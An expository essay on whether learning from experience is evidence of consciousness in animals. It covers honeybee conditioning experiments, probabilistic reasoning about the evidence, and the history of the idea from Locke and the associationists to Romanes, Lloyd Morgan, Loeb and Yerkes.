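# Learning as Evidence of Consciousness in Animals

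## What the learning test claims

Many animals learn from individual experience, and since the 1880s some scientists have taken this as evidence that those animals are conscious. This rule is called the learning test. If it is sound, biologists could estimate when conscious life began, and in which lineages, by finding out which living species learn and working out when learning evolved. Critics reply that learning is a physical process that can occur without consciousness. Other researchers look for more complex forms of learning instead of relying on simple ones.

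In *Colour preference and foraging constancy in the Asian giant honeybee Apis dorsata*, Sudeep, Bhaskar and Somanathan (2026) let wild bees in southern India fly into a mesh cage and drink sugar water from small discs. One group made four feeding trips to grey discs, a shade chosen to be neutral. When these bees were then offered twenty blue and twenty yellow discs, all holding the same weak sugar solution, 21 out of 22 landed first on blue. Another group first made four feeding trips to yellow discs. Given the same choice, all 20 bees in the results landed first on yellow.

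Four trips were enough to replace a strong preference for blue with a strong preference for yellow. The counts show that a bee's past meals affect her present choice, so something inside her must have changed lastingly. They don't show whether the bees had any experience of tasting the sugar or seeing yellow.

Neuroscientists know a fair amount about how honeybees learn. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* (Menzel, 2022) describes work on a single identified neuron that responds when sugar touches a honeybee's tongue. When an experimenter presented an odour and then made this neuron fire, without giving any sugar, the bee learned the odour as if sugar had followed it. The bee learned nothing when the neuron fired before the odour. An account at this level can describe the learning without mentioning feeling. But so could an equally detailed account of a person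 acquiring a taste for coffee, and people do feel things. Finding the mechanism therefore doesn't show whether the bee feels anything. Inferring experience from the bee's learning requires a further premise, which the learning test is meant to supply.

### Consciousness

The test can sound obvious or absurd depending on what a reader takes "conscious" to mean. Here it means phenomenally conscious, which a creature is if there is something it feels like to be that creature. Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, explains this with a ball and a dog. A ball flying across a field feels nothing, whereas the dog chasing it has a point of view from which the chase feels like something. Pain, hunger and the experience of seeing yellow all count, however dim or brief. Many writers use "sentience" for the same thing, though some reserve that word for pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

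Being awake is different from having experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, hardly anyone disputes that animals of many groups sleep, wake, and respond to their surroundings. Someone can accept this without taking a view on whether a waking snail feels anything. Dreams also show the difference, since a dreamer has experiences while asleep.

Experience does not require introspection. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) distinguishes seeing red from being aware of the thought that one is seeing red, which usually involves language. An infant could have the experience long before it has the thought. The psychologist Julian Jaynes, a critic of the learning test, used "consciousness" to mean something introspective.

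Intelligence is harder to separate from experience, because learning is itself part of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block coined the term "access consciousness" for a mental representation's being available for reasoning and for the rational control of action. In principle, an animal could have plenty of access consciousness and feel nothing, or feel intense pain and be unable to solve any puzzle. Still, one thing can be evidence of another without being the same thing. A fever, to take an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a doctor some reason to suspect influenza. Someone who applies the learning test to a bee reasons the same way, with the large difference that doctors can check their suspicions by other means.

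### Learning and inherited behaviour

Learning is a lasting change in an animal's behaviour, or in its readiness to behave, that results from its own experience. The simplest form is habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a repeated stimulus that does not matter. A snail draws in its tentacles when someone taps the surface under it, but after a run of harmless taps it stops doing so and keeps crawling. This does not require the snail to link the tap with anything else.

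*Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* (Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2026) defines associative learning as acquiring information about predictive relationships between events, and divides it into two main categories. In one, Pavlovian conditioning, the animal learns that one stimulus (the conditioned stimulus) predicts another that already matters to it (the unconditioned stimulus). The standard laboratory version with bees uses a hungry bee held in a small tube. She sticks out her tongue when sugar water touches her antennae, but not when she smells an unfamiliar odour. If the experimenter repeatedly gives her a puff of the odour and then the sugar, she soon sticks out her tongue at the odour alone. According to Menzel, bees often learn an odour from a single pairing.

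In instrumental conditioning, also called operant conditioning, an animal learns that an action brings reward or punishment. Kuklovsky and colleagues let thirty free-flying honeybees land on platforms marked with one of two similar shades of yellow. Landing on one shade gave them strong sugar solution, and landing on the other gave them bitter quinine. After thirty such choices, each bee made twenty more with neither sugar nor quinine present, and 26 of the 30 bees picked the right shade at least 60% of the time. A bee landing at random would reach that lenient threshold about one time in four, so guessing would have brought only seven or eight bees to it. Instrumental and Pavlovian conditioning mix in practice. A bee that learns that landing on one shade brings sugar can also learn, through Pavlovian conditioning, to associate that shade with sugar.

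Much sensible behaviour does not depend on individual learning. Raine and Chittka (2007), in *The Adaptive Significance of Sensory Bias in a Foraging Context*, reared nine bumblebee colonies in darkness from queens caught around Würzburg, so that the workers had never seen a flower colour. When offered violet and blue artificial flowers, the workers preferred violet overall, though the typical bee's share of violet choices ranged from 48% in one colony to 64% in another. Around Würzburg, violet flowers yield on average 2.3 times as much sugar as blue ones. When the same colonies foraged outdoors, the colony with the strongest violet bias brought in 41% more nectar than the colony with the weakest. The sample is small, and the correlation between violet bias and nectar only just passes the usual threshold of statistical significance, but it fits the idea that natural selection has adapted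 the bias to the local flowers.

A young bumblebee with this bias towards violet acts as though she knew where the nectar was, though nothing in her own life taught her. Defenders of the learning test, from the naturalist George Romanes onwards, don't count this as evidence of consciousness, because her ancestors' history is enough to explain it. They do count the behaviour of the giant honeybee that switches to yellow after four trips. The distinction is somewhat blurred, since natural selection also produced the honeybee's ability to learn. The bumblebee's unlearned bias also isn't evidence against experience, since violet may look like something to her whether or not she had to learn to seek it.

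### How strong a claim?

"Learning shows consciousness" can mean several things, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

The learning test can mean that learning is sufficient for consciousness, so that anything that learns is conscious. Finding many conscious learners would not prove this, because a single non-conscious learner would refute it.

The learning test can also mean that consciousness requires the capacity to learn. A conscious creature without that capacity would refute this claim. People with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, are plainly conscious and cannot retain new experiences. But they can still learn new actions, as Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, so they are not a counterexample. Someone who watches a sunset and learns nothing from it isn't one either, because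 the claim is about the capacity to learn, not its constant use.

The claim that learning is sufficient for consciousness is easy to confuse with the claim that learning is necessary for it. "Consciousness is necessary for learning" sounds like the necessity claim but is the sufficiency claim, because if nothing can learn without being conscious, then whatever learns is conscious. Specialists have also changed their minds about how much to claim. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues described a list of features, such as selective attention and a flexible system of values, as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal consciousness. Two of the three later co-wrote *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020), which claims only that a similar list is sufficient, and only in living organisms under the actual laws of nature.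 They treat unlimited associative learning, which is open-ended, as a positive marker, so on their view an animal that has it is conscious, and an animal that lacks it may or may not be.

The most modest reading is that learning raises the probability of consciousness. Early investigators identified gold by its shine and softness before anyone knew its atomic structure, and although they were sometimes wrong, shine was still worth looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise presents markers of consciousness as fallible signs that, even in large numbers, are unlikely to guarantee consciousness. A single non-conscious learner is compatible with this reading, but a great many would weaken it.

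### Learning without consciousness

Critics of the test often cite cases of learning without consciousness. The phrase covers three quite different situations, and they do unequal damage.

Sometimes the learner lacks stimulus awareness, meaning that they do not consciously perceive the stimulus. Birch describes an experiment in which experimenters showed people a picture subliminally, so that they were not aware of seeing it, and then gave them an electric shock. The viewers' skin came to show the small electrical response that goes with fear whenever the picture, for instance of a wallaby, appeared.

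Sometimes a learner perceives the stimuli but doesn't know how they are related. Fitch and colleagues explain that psychologists call learning explicit if a person can state the rule afterwards and implicit if not. A person in an experiment might experience every light and tone and learn to respond correctly, yet lack contingency awareness, meaning they don't know that the light predicted the tone.

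Critics say the learner is sometimes not conscious. The best-known candidate is a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have cut its connection with the brain. Shocks to the hind legs can still produce forms of conditioning and avoidance learning below the cut, and Birch observes that no information about those shocks could reach the brain.

Only a learner that is not conscious at all would contradict the claim that whatever learns is conscious. The people in the wallaby experiment were awake and having experiences, just not of the wallaby, so a defender of the test can accept the result and still hold that only conscious creatures learn. The result does weaken the test indirectly, because if a human brain can link a picture with a shock when the picture produces no experience, an animal might conceivably have only that sort of process. Learning without knowledge of the relation weakens the test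 least, at least for phenomenal consciousness, since no one supposes that a bee must be able to state a rule about yellow to see yellow. Learning in a severed cord refutes the claim only on the assumption, which nearly everyone makes, that the cord itself feels nothing.

### Evidence as a ratio

How much should learning move anyone's opinion? Probability theory gives a definite answer, provided that one can fill in the numbers. A trait is evidence of consciousness to the extent that it is more common among conscious creatures than among non-conscious ones. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

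probability of the trait if the creature is conscious ÷ probability of the trait if it is not

Multiplying the odds that one gave to consciousness beforehand by this ratio gives the odds that one should hold after finding the trait.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose 100 species all learn in some way and 20 of them are conscious, so the starting probability that any one of them is conscious is 0.2. Suppose also that 95% of the conscious species and 60% of the non-conscious ones have a certain simple ability. Then 19 conscious species and 48 non-conscious ones have it. Finding the ability in a species raises the probability that it is conscious only slightly, from 0.2 to 19/67, or about 0.28, because conscious species are only about 1.6 times (0.95 ÷ 0.60) as likely to have it as non-conscious ones.

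A rarer ability might be present in 60% of the conscious species and 5% of the others, a ratio of 12. Twelve conscious species and four non-conscious ones would then have it, so finding it in a species would raise the probability that the species is conscious from 0.2 to 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Many fewer conscious species have this ability, but it is much better evidence because very few non-conscious species have it.

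If a species lacks the simple ability, the probability that it is conscious drops from 0.2 to about 0.03, because only one conscious species in the example lacks that ability, compared with 32 non-conscious ones. If it lacks the rarer ability, the probability drops only to about 0.10. A trait can therefore be strong evidence of consciousness when present but weak evidence against it when absent, which is how Birch and colleagues regard their own marker. The strict claims that learning is sufficient or necessary for consciousness are the limiting cases. If learning were sufficient, no non-conscious species would learn, and the bottom of the ratio would be zero. If it were necessary, every conscious species would learn, and the top would be one.

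| Invented example, starting from 0.2 | Conscious species with the ability | Non-conscious species with it | Probability if present | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ability | 95% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Rarer ability | 60% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Nobody has the real figures. The denominator of the ratio is harder to estimate, because that requires a sample of creatures already known to learn and to lack experience, and if biologists could identify such creatures they would not need the test. The argument therefore relies heavily on evidence from subliminal pictures and severed spinal cords as a substitute for that sample, and how good a substitute it is remains open to dispute. The starting probability is also a matter of opinion. Someone who began at 0.02 instead of 0.2 would end up at only about 0.20 after finding the rarer ability.

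If an animal passes two tests by the same mechanism, multiplying their likelihood ratios overstates the evidence that it is conscious. An animal that passed the first test would be expected to pass the second, whether or not it feels anything.

The main positions differ over which kinds of learning are evidence of consciousness. Romanes and those who followed him accepted any learning from individual experience, since they doubted that a creature without a mind could learn this way. Jaynes accepted no learning as evidence, however clever, because he held that learning works just as well without consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka accept only a demanding kind, which they call unlimited associative learning, and hold that simpler conditioning occurs in animals that feel nothing.

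## How the association of ideas came to imply consciousness

Jaynes began his career by studying learning in animals from protozoa to cats, hoping to chart the evolution of consciousness, but later decided that learning had nothing to do with consciousness. In *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, a lecture he gave in 1983, he blamed the mistake on the English philosopher John Locke and on empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. By his account, empiricists pictured the mind as a space in which ideas float about, and took this to be consciousness. They also thought that when a person perceives things together, the ideas of those things stick together. On this view, an animal that learned was associating ideas and was therefore conscious.

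Locke held that ideas are conscious. He said much less about association, which later writers made the explanation of learning.

### Locke on ideas and on birds

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published at the end of 1689, Locke compared the mind at its start to white paper and held that everything written on it comes from experience. By an "idea" he meant whatever occupies the mind when someone thinks, such as whiteness, hardness, an elephant or drunkenness. Some ideas come through the senses, and others come from what he called reflection, in which the mind notices its own operations, such as doubting and willing.

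Locke argued in *Of Ideas in general, and their Original* that having ideas and perceiving are the same thing, and that nobody can think without being conscious of it. He was arguing against philosophers, chiefly followers of René Descartes, who said that the soul thinks constantly, even in dreamless sleep. Locke replied that they might as well say a man is always hungry but doesn't always feel it, even though hunger consists in the feeling. He also argued that if a sleeper's soul had pleasures and pains the man knew nothing about, the soul and the man would be two different persons.

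Locke defined consciousness as "the perception of what passes in a man's own mind". That sounds like introspection, but scholars disagree about whether he meant a further perception directed at the idea or simply having the idea. His remarks on children suggest that introspection isn't required. He wrote that small children take in light, colours and sounds from the start but pay little attention to the workings of their own minds until they are older, and that some people scarcely ever do. If all ideas are conscious, these children are conscious without reflecting. In that case, Locke's notion is closer to phenomenal consciousness than to the introspective kind that Jaynes had in mind.

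The doctrine makes memory hard to explain, because a tune that someone knows but isn't thinking of cannot be an idea in the mind. Locke accepted this in *Of Retention*. He wrote that stored ideas are "actually nowhere" and that memory is the power to revive an earlier perception, together with a sense of having had it before.

In the same chapter, Locke discussed birds that learn tunes. He granted that a noise might drive a bird away mechanically. The sound would stir the animal spirits (a fine fluid that physicians of his time thought ran through the nerves), their motion would reach the wing muscles, and the bird would fly off, which helps keep it alive. But copying a tune played on a pipe does nothing for a bird's safety. The bird also keeps practising after the music has stopped, even the next day, and gradually gets closer to the notes. Locke concluded that it must have a pattern to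 compare its own notes with, and that this pattern must be an idea in its memory.

This is a kind of learning test, almost two centuries before Romanes's. Like his, it excludes behaviour that nature could have built in for the animal's protection and counts behaviour that the animal has acquired. The bird's progress shows that it has retained something. Locke concluded that this was a perception because he couldn't conceive how traces that the pipe had left in the brain could guide the bird's later attempts. This is the most important step in his argument and also the weakest, since a machine could use physical traces in this way by recording a tune, comparing its own output with the recording and correcting the difference a little each time.

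Locke didn't rely on learning to attribute perception to animals, either. In *An essay concerning human understanding*, he supposed that all animals perceive to some degree, including oysters, whose senses he thought were few and dull because a creature fixed in one place would gain little from better ones. He thought that plants that fold when touched do so by mere mechanism, as a rope shortens when wet. He offered this boundary between animals and plants as a conjecture.

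### Association before and after Hume

Locke added the chapter *Of the Association of Ideas* to the fourth edition of the *Essay* in 1700. It is mostly about how people go wrong, and it doesn't offer a theory of learning. Locke says that reason traces the natural connections between ideas. Chance and custom create other connections, which he treats as a mild madness that almost everyone has. A man who once made himself sick on honey feels ill when he hears its name. A child whose maid tells goblin stories may fear the dark for life. A young gentleman who learned to dance in a room with an old trunk could dance well only when that trunk, or one like it, was there. Locke's advice is for parents and tutors, and he doesn't discuss animals in the chapter.

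A psychologist today would explain the honey example as Pavlovian conditioning, so Locke had certainly noticed the phenomenon, but he didn't think people normally acquire knowledge this way. He also suggested a bodily cause. Habits of thought, like habits of movement, seemed to him to be motions of the animal spirits, which wear a smooth path by repetition. Once a tune has begun in a musician's head, its notes follow in order while his attention is elsewhere, just as his fingers find the organ keys. Locke thought the spirits probably cause the ideas too, though he declined to decide.

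The Scottish philosopher David Hume treated association, previously seen as a disorder, as the ordinary working of the mind. In *Of the Association of Ideas*, he remarked that no philosopher had tried to list the principles of association, and named three: resemblance, contiguity in time or place, and cause and effect. Elsewhere he likened association to a force of attraction, with effects as remarkable in the mental world as in the natural one.

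Hume also applied the association of ideas to animals. According to Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Descartes had denied that animals have reason because they cannot converse or solve problems in general, however well they do particular tasks. Hume, in *Of the reason of animals*, set a much lower standard. A dog hears anger in his master's voice and expects a beating. If beatings begin to follow a different sign, the dog comes to expect them after that sign instead. Hume thought that custom was enough for this, without reasoning, both in dogs and in most human affairs. After repeated experience of two things together, the appearance of one leads the imagination to the other.

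Hume inferred by analogy that the dog has an inner life. Animals act as we do, so we judge that what goes on inside them resembles what goes on inside us. He concluded that if people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must fit both, and a theory too refined for a dog or a child is false. *Hume's Touchstone* (2010) describes how he tested his own account of causal inference against this rule and judged that it passed. But if someone could explain the dog's learning without ideas, the rule would give them reason to explain much of human learning without ideas too.

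In *Of the Reason of Animals*, the later version of his argument, Hume gave the example of an old greyhound that leaves the hard running to younger dogs and waits where the hare will double back. He called learning from experience an instinct or "mechanical power, that acts in us unknown to ourselves", referring to the passage from one idea to the next. The dog sees the whip and conceives of the pain, but neither the dog nor a person in a similar position notices the custom that leads from one to the other.

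David Hartley, an English physician, used association to explain nearly everything in the mind, including memory, reasoning, emotion and voluntary movement. His *Observations on Man* (1749) states that if sensations A, B and C occur together often enough, A alone will call up b and c, the ideas that B and C leave behind. A child who has often seen, smelled and tasted oranges will think of the smell and taste on seeing one. Hartley paired this law with a second one about the body, in which sensations go with vibrations in the nerves and brain, and these leave fainter vibrations behind. Vibrations that have occurred together come to set off one another's faint copies.

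Hartley had described association in terms of both ideas and vibrations in the nerves. His followers kept the description in terms of ideas but soon began to drop the vibrations, whose physics was outdated. Joseph Priestley left them out of his 1775 abridgement. British psychologists therefore inherited the description in terms of ideas, which probably mattered a good deal to the later history of the learning test.

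James Mill's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind* (1829) is the most thorough work in this tradition. Mill derived association from contiguity alone and held that its strength depends on how often and how vividly things have occurred together. He also thought that "conscious" adds nothing to "feeling", so that someone pricked by a pin who reports being conscious of the pain is only repeating that it hurts. His son John Stuart Mill brought associationism to a much wider public.

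Two books published in 1855 brought the association of ideas closer to animals. In *The Senses and the Intellect*, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain included movements among the things that contiguity joins. He proposed that we learn new skills when a movement made at random brings pleasure and so persists, which extended association to what psychologists now call instrumental conditioning. In *Principles of Psychology*, Herbert Spencer extended association across generations. He thought that connections repeated through many lives become fixed in the inherited nervous system, so that instinct is the stored habit of ancestors. Biologists no longer accept this account, but Spencer had arranged reflex, instinct, memory and reason in a single series produced by evolution four years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

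### The argument in steps

Put together, these doctrines give the reasoning that Jaynes complained of. The arrangement is a reconstruction, and the parts come from different people.

1. The animal learns from its own experience. Observation supplies this, as with Locke's birds and Hume's dog.
2. Learning is association. This comes from Hume for expectations, from Hartley for almost every mental acquisition, and from Bain for movements.
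3. What the animal associates is ideas. Locke supplied the notion of an idea, and Hume extended the association of ideas to animals.
4. Ideas are conscious. This is Locke's doctrine, and James Mill made it a matter of what the words mean.
5. So the animal is conscious.
6. So the history of learning is the history of consciousness. Spencer supplied the evolutionary series that gives this step its sense.

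The claim that all learning is association is too broad, because habituation is a form of learning that isn't associative. A defender can fix this by speaking only of associative learning, but the test then leaves out habituation.

The main problem with the argument is that "idea" can mean two things. If an idea is by definition something the creature is conscious of, as it was for Locke, then step 4 holds, but step 3 becomes a large claim about animals that watching a dog learn to fear a whip doesn't establish. If an idea is whatever inner state stands in for the whip or the pain, then step 3 is easy to accept, but such a state might not be conscious, so step 4 is unsupported. The argument works only if "idea" has the same meaning in both steps, and on either meaning one of them lacks support.

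### Are ideas always conscious?

Locke held that there is no perception if the mind takes no notice. When a person is deep in thought, he argued, a noise may move the ear in the usual way without being perceived. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz disagreed in a chapter-by-chapter reply to Locke that he finished in about 1704. He used the example of someone on a beach who hears the roar of the sea, which is made up of the noises of separate waves. The listener could not pick out any of these noises alone, but Leibniz argued that the listener must perceive each of them slightly, since a hundred thousand nothings cannot add up to something.

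Leibniz's argument isn't conclusive, because hearing might have a threshold, just as a doorbell that needs a firm push doesn't ring slightly at a light touch. Still, he had described a coherent alternative to Locke, in which perceiving is distinct from being aware of perceiving. On that view an unnoticed perception need not be a contradiction, so Locke's remark about hunger loses its force. Leibniz's reply remained unpublished until 1765, so it had little chance to influence Hume or Hartley.

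The question came up again in Britain through the study of association. Sir William Hamilton, a Scottish philosopher, told his students that the thought of the mountain Ben Lomond had once led him straight to the thought of the Prussian school system. When he considered why, he remembered meeting a German on the summit. The German led to Germany, Germany to Prussia, and Prussia to its schools, but these middle links hadn't come to mind at the time. Hamilton concluded that an idea can connect others in a chain of association without being conscious.

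In his 1865 criticism of Hamilton, John Stuart Mill suggested two other possibilities. Hamilton might have been conscious of the middle ideas for an instant and then forgotten them, or there might have been no middle ideas, only changes in the nerves. Mill could make clear sense of Hamilton's proposal only in the second form. Mill's answer keeps the rule that ideas are conscious by allowing that some links in a chain of association may not be ideas. This makes it harder to argue from association to consciousness in a dog.

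Physiologists were meanwhile collecting similar cases. William Carpenter used "unconscious cerebration" for brain activity that produces a result without the person being conscious of the steps, as when someone gives up trying to recall a name and it comes to them an hour later. In Germany, Hermann von Helmholtz wrote of unconscious inferences in perception. If you press a finger against the outer corner of your closed eye, a patch of light appears on the side towards your nose, even though you know your finger is causing it. Light that reaches the outer part of the retina normally comes from that side, and Helmholtz held that long experience leads people to place the patch there.

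Locke had come close to this. He wrote that when we look at a globe of one colour, the eye supplies only a flat circle with varied shading, which habit turns into the perception of a solid ball without our noticing. He explained this by the speed of mental acts and the ease that comes with practice. He could say that the flat circle is barely conscious rather than unconscious, but neither he nor Leibniz could tell the difference except by asking people who said they hadn't noticed it.

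All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from conscious people, most of whom end up conscious of something, such as a roar, a name or a patch of light. So it cannot show that a creature with no conscious experience could learn. But it does make it hard to treat the claim that ideas are conscious as beyond dispute.

### Association in the nerves

Hartley's theory of vibrations raises a more direct difficulty. His law for vibrations has the same form as his law for ideas, but it describes only events in the body. If nervous events that occur together come to trigger one another, that alone could explain why a dog cowers at a raised whip. Hartley was wrong about the vibrations, but modern neuroscience explains learning in the same general way, as in the honeybee work in which the firing of one neuron took the place of a sugar reward.

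Hartley accepted both his bodily law and the mental one, and a defender of the test can do the same. But learning was supposed to imply ideas because association was understood as a relation between ideas. If nerves can also form associations, learning alone doesn't establish that an animal has ideas, and what the animal is linking has to be investigated. Twentieth-century experimenters found ways to test whether a rat connects a signal with a movement or with a representation of the coming food, though even that representation might be unconscious.

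The final step also requires the claim that consciousness depends on the capacity to learn, which is not part of the doctrine of association. Without that claim, we can conclude only that consciousness began no later than the first animal that could learn.

### How much of this is Locke's?

Jaynes is right about the most important premise. Locke said explicitly that there is no thinking without consciousness of it, and his argument about birds goes from learning to ideas, just as Jaynes describes. The picture of ideas floating in a mental space fits Locke less well, because he thought an idea was nowhere when it was not in the mind.

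The laws of association come mostly from writers other than Locke, whose chapter gives no list of them. Jaynes mentions contiguity and contrast, which both go back to Aristotle's remarks on recollection. Hume listed contiguity but did not treat contrast as a separate principle. The claim that learning in general consists of association comes from Hume and Hartley. Locke thought of association more narrowly, as what makes a grown man unable to dance without a trunk in the room. Jaynes did leave room for Locke's successors by adding "and empiricism" to his name.

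Locke was the furthest from equating the two histories. He thought that oysters had a dull sort of perception, and he didn't ask whether they could learn anything.

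## Learning as the test of animal mind, 1880 to 1915

In the 1880s George Romanes, a younger friend of Charles Darwin, made learning the test of whether an animal has a mind. He wanted to trace the evolution of mind through the whole animal kingdom, as Spencer had tried to do, so he needed a rule for telling which animals had minds.

### Romanes's test

In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), Romanes started from the premise that each of us directly knows only our own mind. We infer other minds from what bodies do, by analogy with what our own bodies do when we think and feel. Nobody infers a mind from the flow of a river, because it is too unlike us and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. We have more reason to infer a mind in an animal that seems to choose.

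Romanes saw that apparent choice isn't enough evidence of mind. If an injury cuts the connection between a man's brain and his legs, his foot still draws back when someone pinches it, though he feels nothing there. The movement looks purposeful, but the spinal cord produces it without the brain. A naturalist therefore needed a way to tell whether a crab was choosing or only reacting as the man's foot does.

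Romanes regarded a reflex as the working of inherited machinery, which always produces the same movement in response to the same stimulus. So he asked whether an organism learns "to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones" as a result of its own experience. If it does, he argued, reflexes can't fully explain its behaviour, because heredity cannot have provided in advance for changes to the inherited machinery during one animal's life.

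Romanes gave the example of a hungry dog that smells meat and eats it, which might be a reflex. Then someone teaches the dog to wait for a spoken signal. The dog could not have inherited a response to that particular signal, so Romanes held that we now have the same kind of evidence for the dog's mind as for another person's.

The comparison with other people gives the test much of its force. Anyone who rejects the dog's mind merely because it is inferred must also reject their neighbour's. Students of insects had already met this kind of stubborn doubt. Rasmussen reports in *Invertebrate Psychology before and after Darwin* that the eighteenth-century French entomologist Antoine Réaumur complained that critics denied insects intelligence because their behaviour was too uniform. He predicted that more varied behaviour would not persuade people determined to refuse insects souls. Still, we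 have better evidence for the neighbour's mind, because the neighbour has a body like ours and can talk. Romanes agreed that the analogy weakens as animals become less like us. For insects, he claimed only that human psychology was the best available model of their minds.

Romanes needed the argument from heredity to show that learning rules out any unconscious mechanism, but learning rules out only a fixed reflex. Although an animal can't inherit a response to one trainer's signal, it can inherit nerves that change with use, and this unconscious mechanism would produce responses that no ancestor made.

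In *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), Romanes remarked that the nerves of the stomach adapt its movements to its own past so well that, if the stomach were an animal, we might think it dimly intelligent. He defended learning as a test of mind by saying there was no evidence that anything without a mind learns "in any considerable measure". This made the test depend on how much an animal learns, and Romanes never said how much was enough.

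He did not, however, take failure on his test to show that an animal lacked consciousness. The animal might have a poor memory, or too little mind to cope with new circumstances, and he thought that consciousness had probably appeared long before any animal could pass the test.

### Lloyd Morgan and consciousness as a guide

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who taught at Bristol, began as a severe critic of this programme. *Animal Intelligence* consists largely of stories from Romanes's correspondents, and in 1886 Morgan complained that they mixed what they saw with what they inferred. *Building a science of animal minds* (Fitzpatrick and Goodrich) describes his example of an orangutan that untied three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key. The witness reported that the animal had recognised the obstacle to its desires, which nobody could have observed.

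Morgan's deeper worry was that we can't ask the orangutan whether we have guessed its thoughts correctly, as we can ask another person. He compared studying animal minds in this way to doing astronomy with mirrors of unknown curvature. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich report that he also thought Romanes's division of behaviour into reflex, instinct and reason was "inapplicable in practice", because applying it meant already knowing which actions were conscious.

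By the early 1890s Morgan was more hopeful, and was running experiments on young chicks and ducklings. In *Animal Behaviour*, Morgan (1900) distinguished consciousness that merely accompanies what a body does from consciousness that guides it, two things Romanes had conflated. A healthy frog presumably feels its own reflexes, though a frog without the relevant brain centres can perform them too. Morgan called the guiding kind effective consciousness, and his evidence for it was that an animal profited by its individual experience. He found no hint of it in plants.

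Morgan's main example is a chick that pecks at a piece of egg and swallows it, then pecks at meal soaked in bitter quinine, spits it out and wipes its bill. An unconscious automaton could do all of this. But later the chick may shake its head and wipe its bill at the mere sight of the meal. Morgan thought that the sight brings back something of the earlier experience, and that its unpleasantness keeps the chick from pecking. A sceptic would have to suppose an "organic association" that closely imitated the conscious one, which Morgan found harder to believe than consciousness.

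This version improves on Romanes's by offering a reason why learning and consciousness should go together, which is that consciousness steers behaviour. However, Morgan gave no independent evidence that it does. He wrote that connections form between the centres of control in the brain and the centres of inherited response, and admitted that he didn't know how a feeling takes effect through them. If those connections are enough to stop the peck, the feeling might only accompany the process without affecting it. An organic association is much easier to believe in now that neuroscientists have traced part of one in the honeybee.

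Morgan is best known for a rule of 1894, later called Morgan's Canon, which forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. The rule is for choosing between mental faculties, so it does not count against the chick's consciousness. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan attributed most animal behavior to association based on sense-experience, which he regarded as a low faculty of a conscious mind.

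### Loeb and the animals that fail

Jacques Loeb, a German-born physiologist at the University of Chicago, used learning mainly to deny that animals were conscious. He was known for his work on tropisms, in which a stimulus such as light forces an animal to turn and move in a certain direction. Young caterpillars of one moth species climb to the tips of branches in spring, where the first leaves open, as though they were looking for food. Loeb put some in a glass tube with one end towards a window and leaves at the other. They gathered at the bright end and starved.

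In *Comparative Physiology of the Brain and Comparative Psychology*, Loeb (1900) made associative memory the criterion of consciousness. He meant a mechanism by which one stimulus comes to produce the effects of another that once acted at about the same time. He held that an animal has associative memory, and is therefore conscious, if it can be trained to react in a desired way to a sign. He saw no reason to grant consciousness to an animal that has only tropisms.

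Loeb inferred from an animal's failure to learn that it was not conscious, which Romanes had refused to do. The caterpillars' starvation is good evidence that they weren't searching for leaves, but it doesn't settle whether they experienced the light. To conclude that an animal that cannot associate feels nothing, Loeb needed the further claim that consciousness depends on associative memory, which the tropism experiments do not test.

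### Yerkes's six signs

Robert Yerkes, a young psychologist at Harvard, thought that Loeb had the wrong criterion and that no single criterion was enough. In *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic* (1905), he said he was looking for signs of consciousness rather than proofs. He wrote that a logician asks whether an inference must be true, whereas a naturalist asks whether it works as a guide to action. We have only practical certainty that other people are conscious, and he thought we should expect no more with animals.

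He listed six signs, three of structure and three of function, roughly in order of increasing importance, and tried them on the sea anemone.

| Sign | What Yerkes concluded about the sea anemone |
|---|---|
| General form of the body | Too unlike any clearly conscious animal to count in its favour |
| Nervous system | Also too unlike |
| Specialisation within the nervous system | Enough for bare sentience at most |
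| Discrimination: reacting differently to different stimuli | Present, for both the kind and the strength of a stimulus |
| Modifiability: changing its reactions with experience | Not yet seen, but careful study would probably find it |
| Initiative: varied and apparently spontaneous reactions | Not seen, though little studied |

Of the functional signs, discrimination indicated a sensory grade of consciousness, modifiability an intelligent grade and initiative a rational grade. By these signs, the anemone probably had the lowest grade and showed no sign of the others.

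Yerkes had several reasons for thinking learning too coarse a criterion to use alone. The most important was that all living matter seemed to him modifiable. No one had proved that any organism was incapable of profiting by experience, and he put the burden of proof on those who said that some were. If he was right, learning has a likelihood ratio of one and can't separate conscious organisms from the rest. Yerkes noted that the only way to avoid this problem is to assume that consciousness accompanies all living matter, and that anyone who assumes this doesn't need a criterion.

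Yerkes also pointed out that animals differ greatly in how fast they learn. By his rough figures, a crayfish might need a hundred or more experiences to learn what a frog learns in twenty, a dog in five and a person in one. A yes-or-no test doesn't record these differences, and using one can lead experimenters to stop too soon. The German physiologist Albrecht Bethe gave a crab about five chances to learn to avoid a dangerous object, and when it failed he concluded that it had no mental life. Yerkes asked who was to decide how many chances "the poor brute" should get, since the same animal might learn in ten trials.

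Another problem with Loeb's criterion is that associative memory is only one way experience can modify an animal, so evidence of a change with experience doesn't by itself show that the animal has associated anything. Yerkes wanted experimenters to find out how an animal learns as well as whether it does, and he took the different kinds of learning (associative, imitative and rational) as signs of different grades of consciousness. Supporters of unlimited associative learning now also treat a particular kind of learning as a sign of consciousness, but they define it much more exactly.

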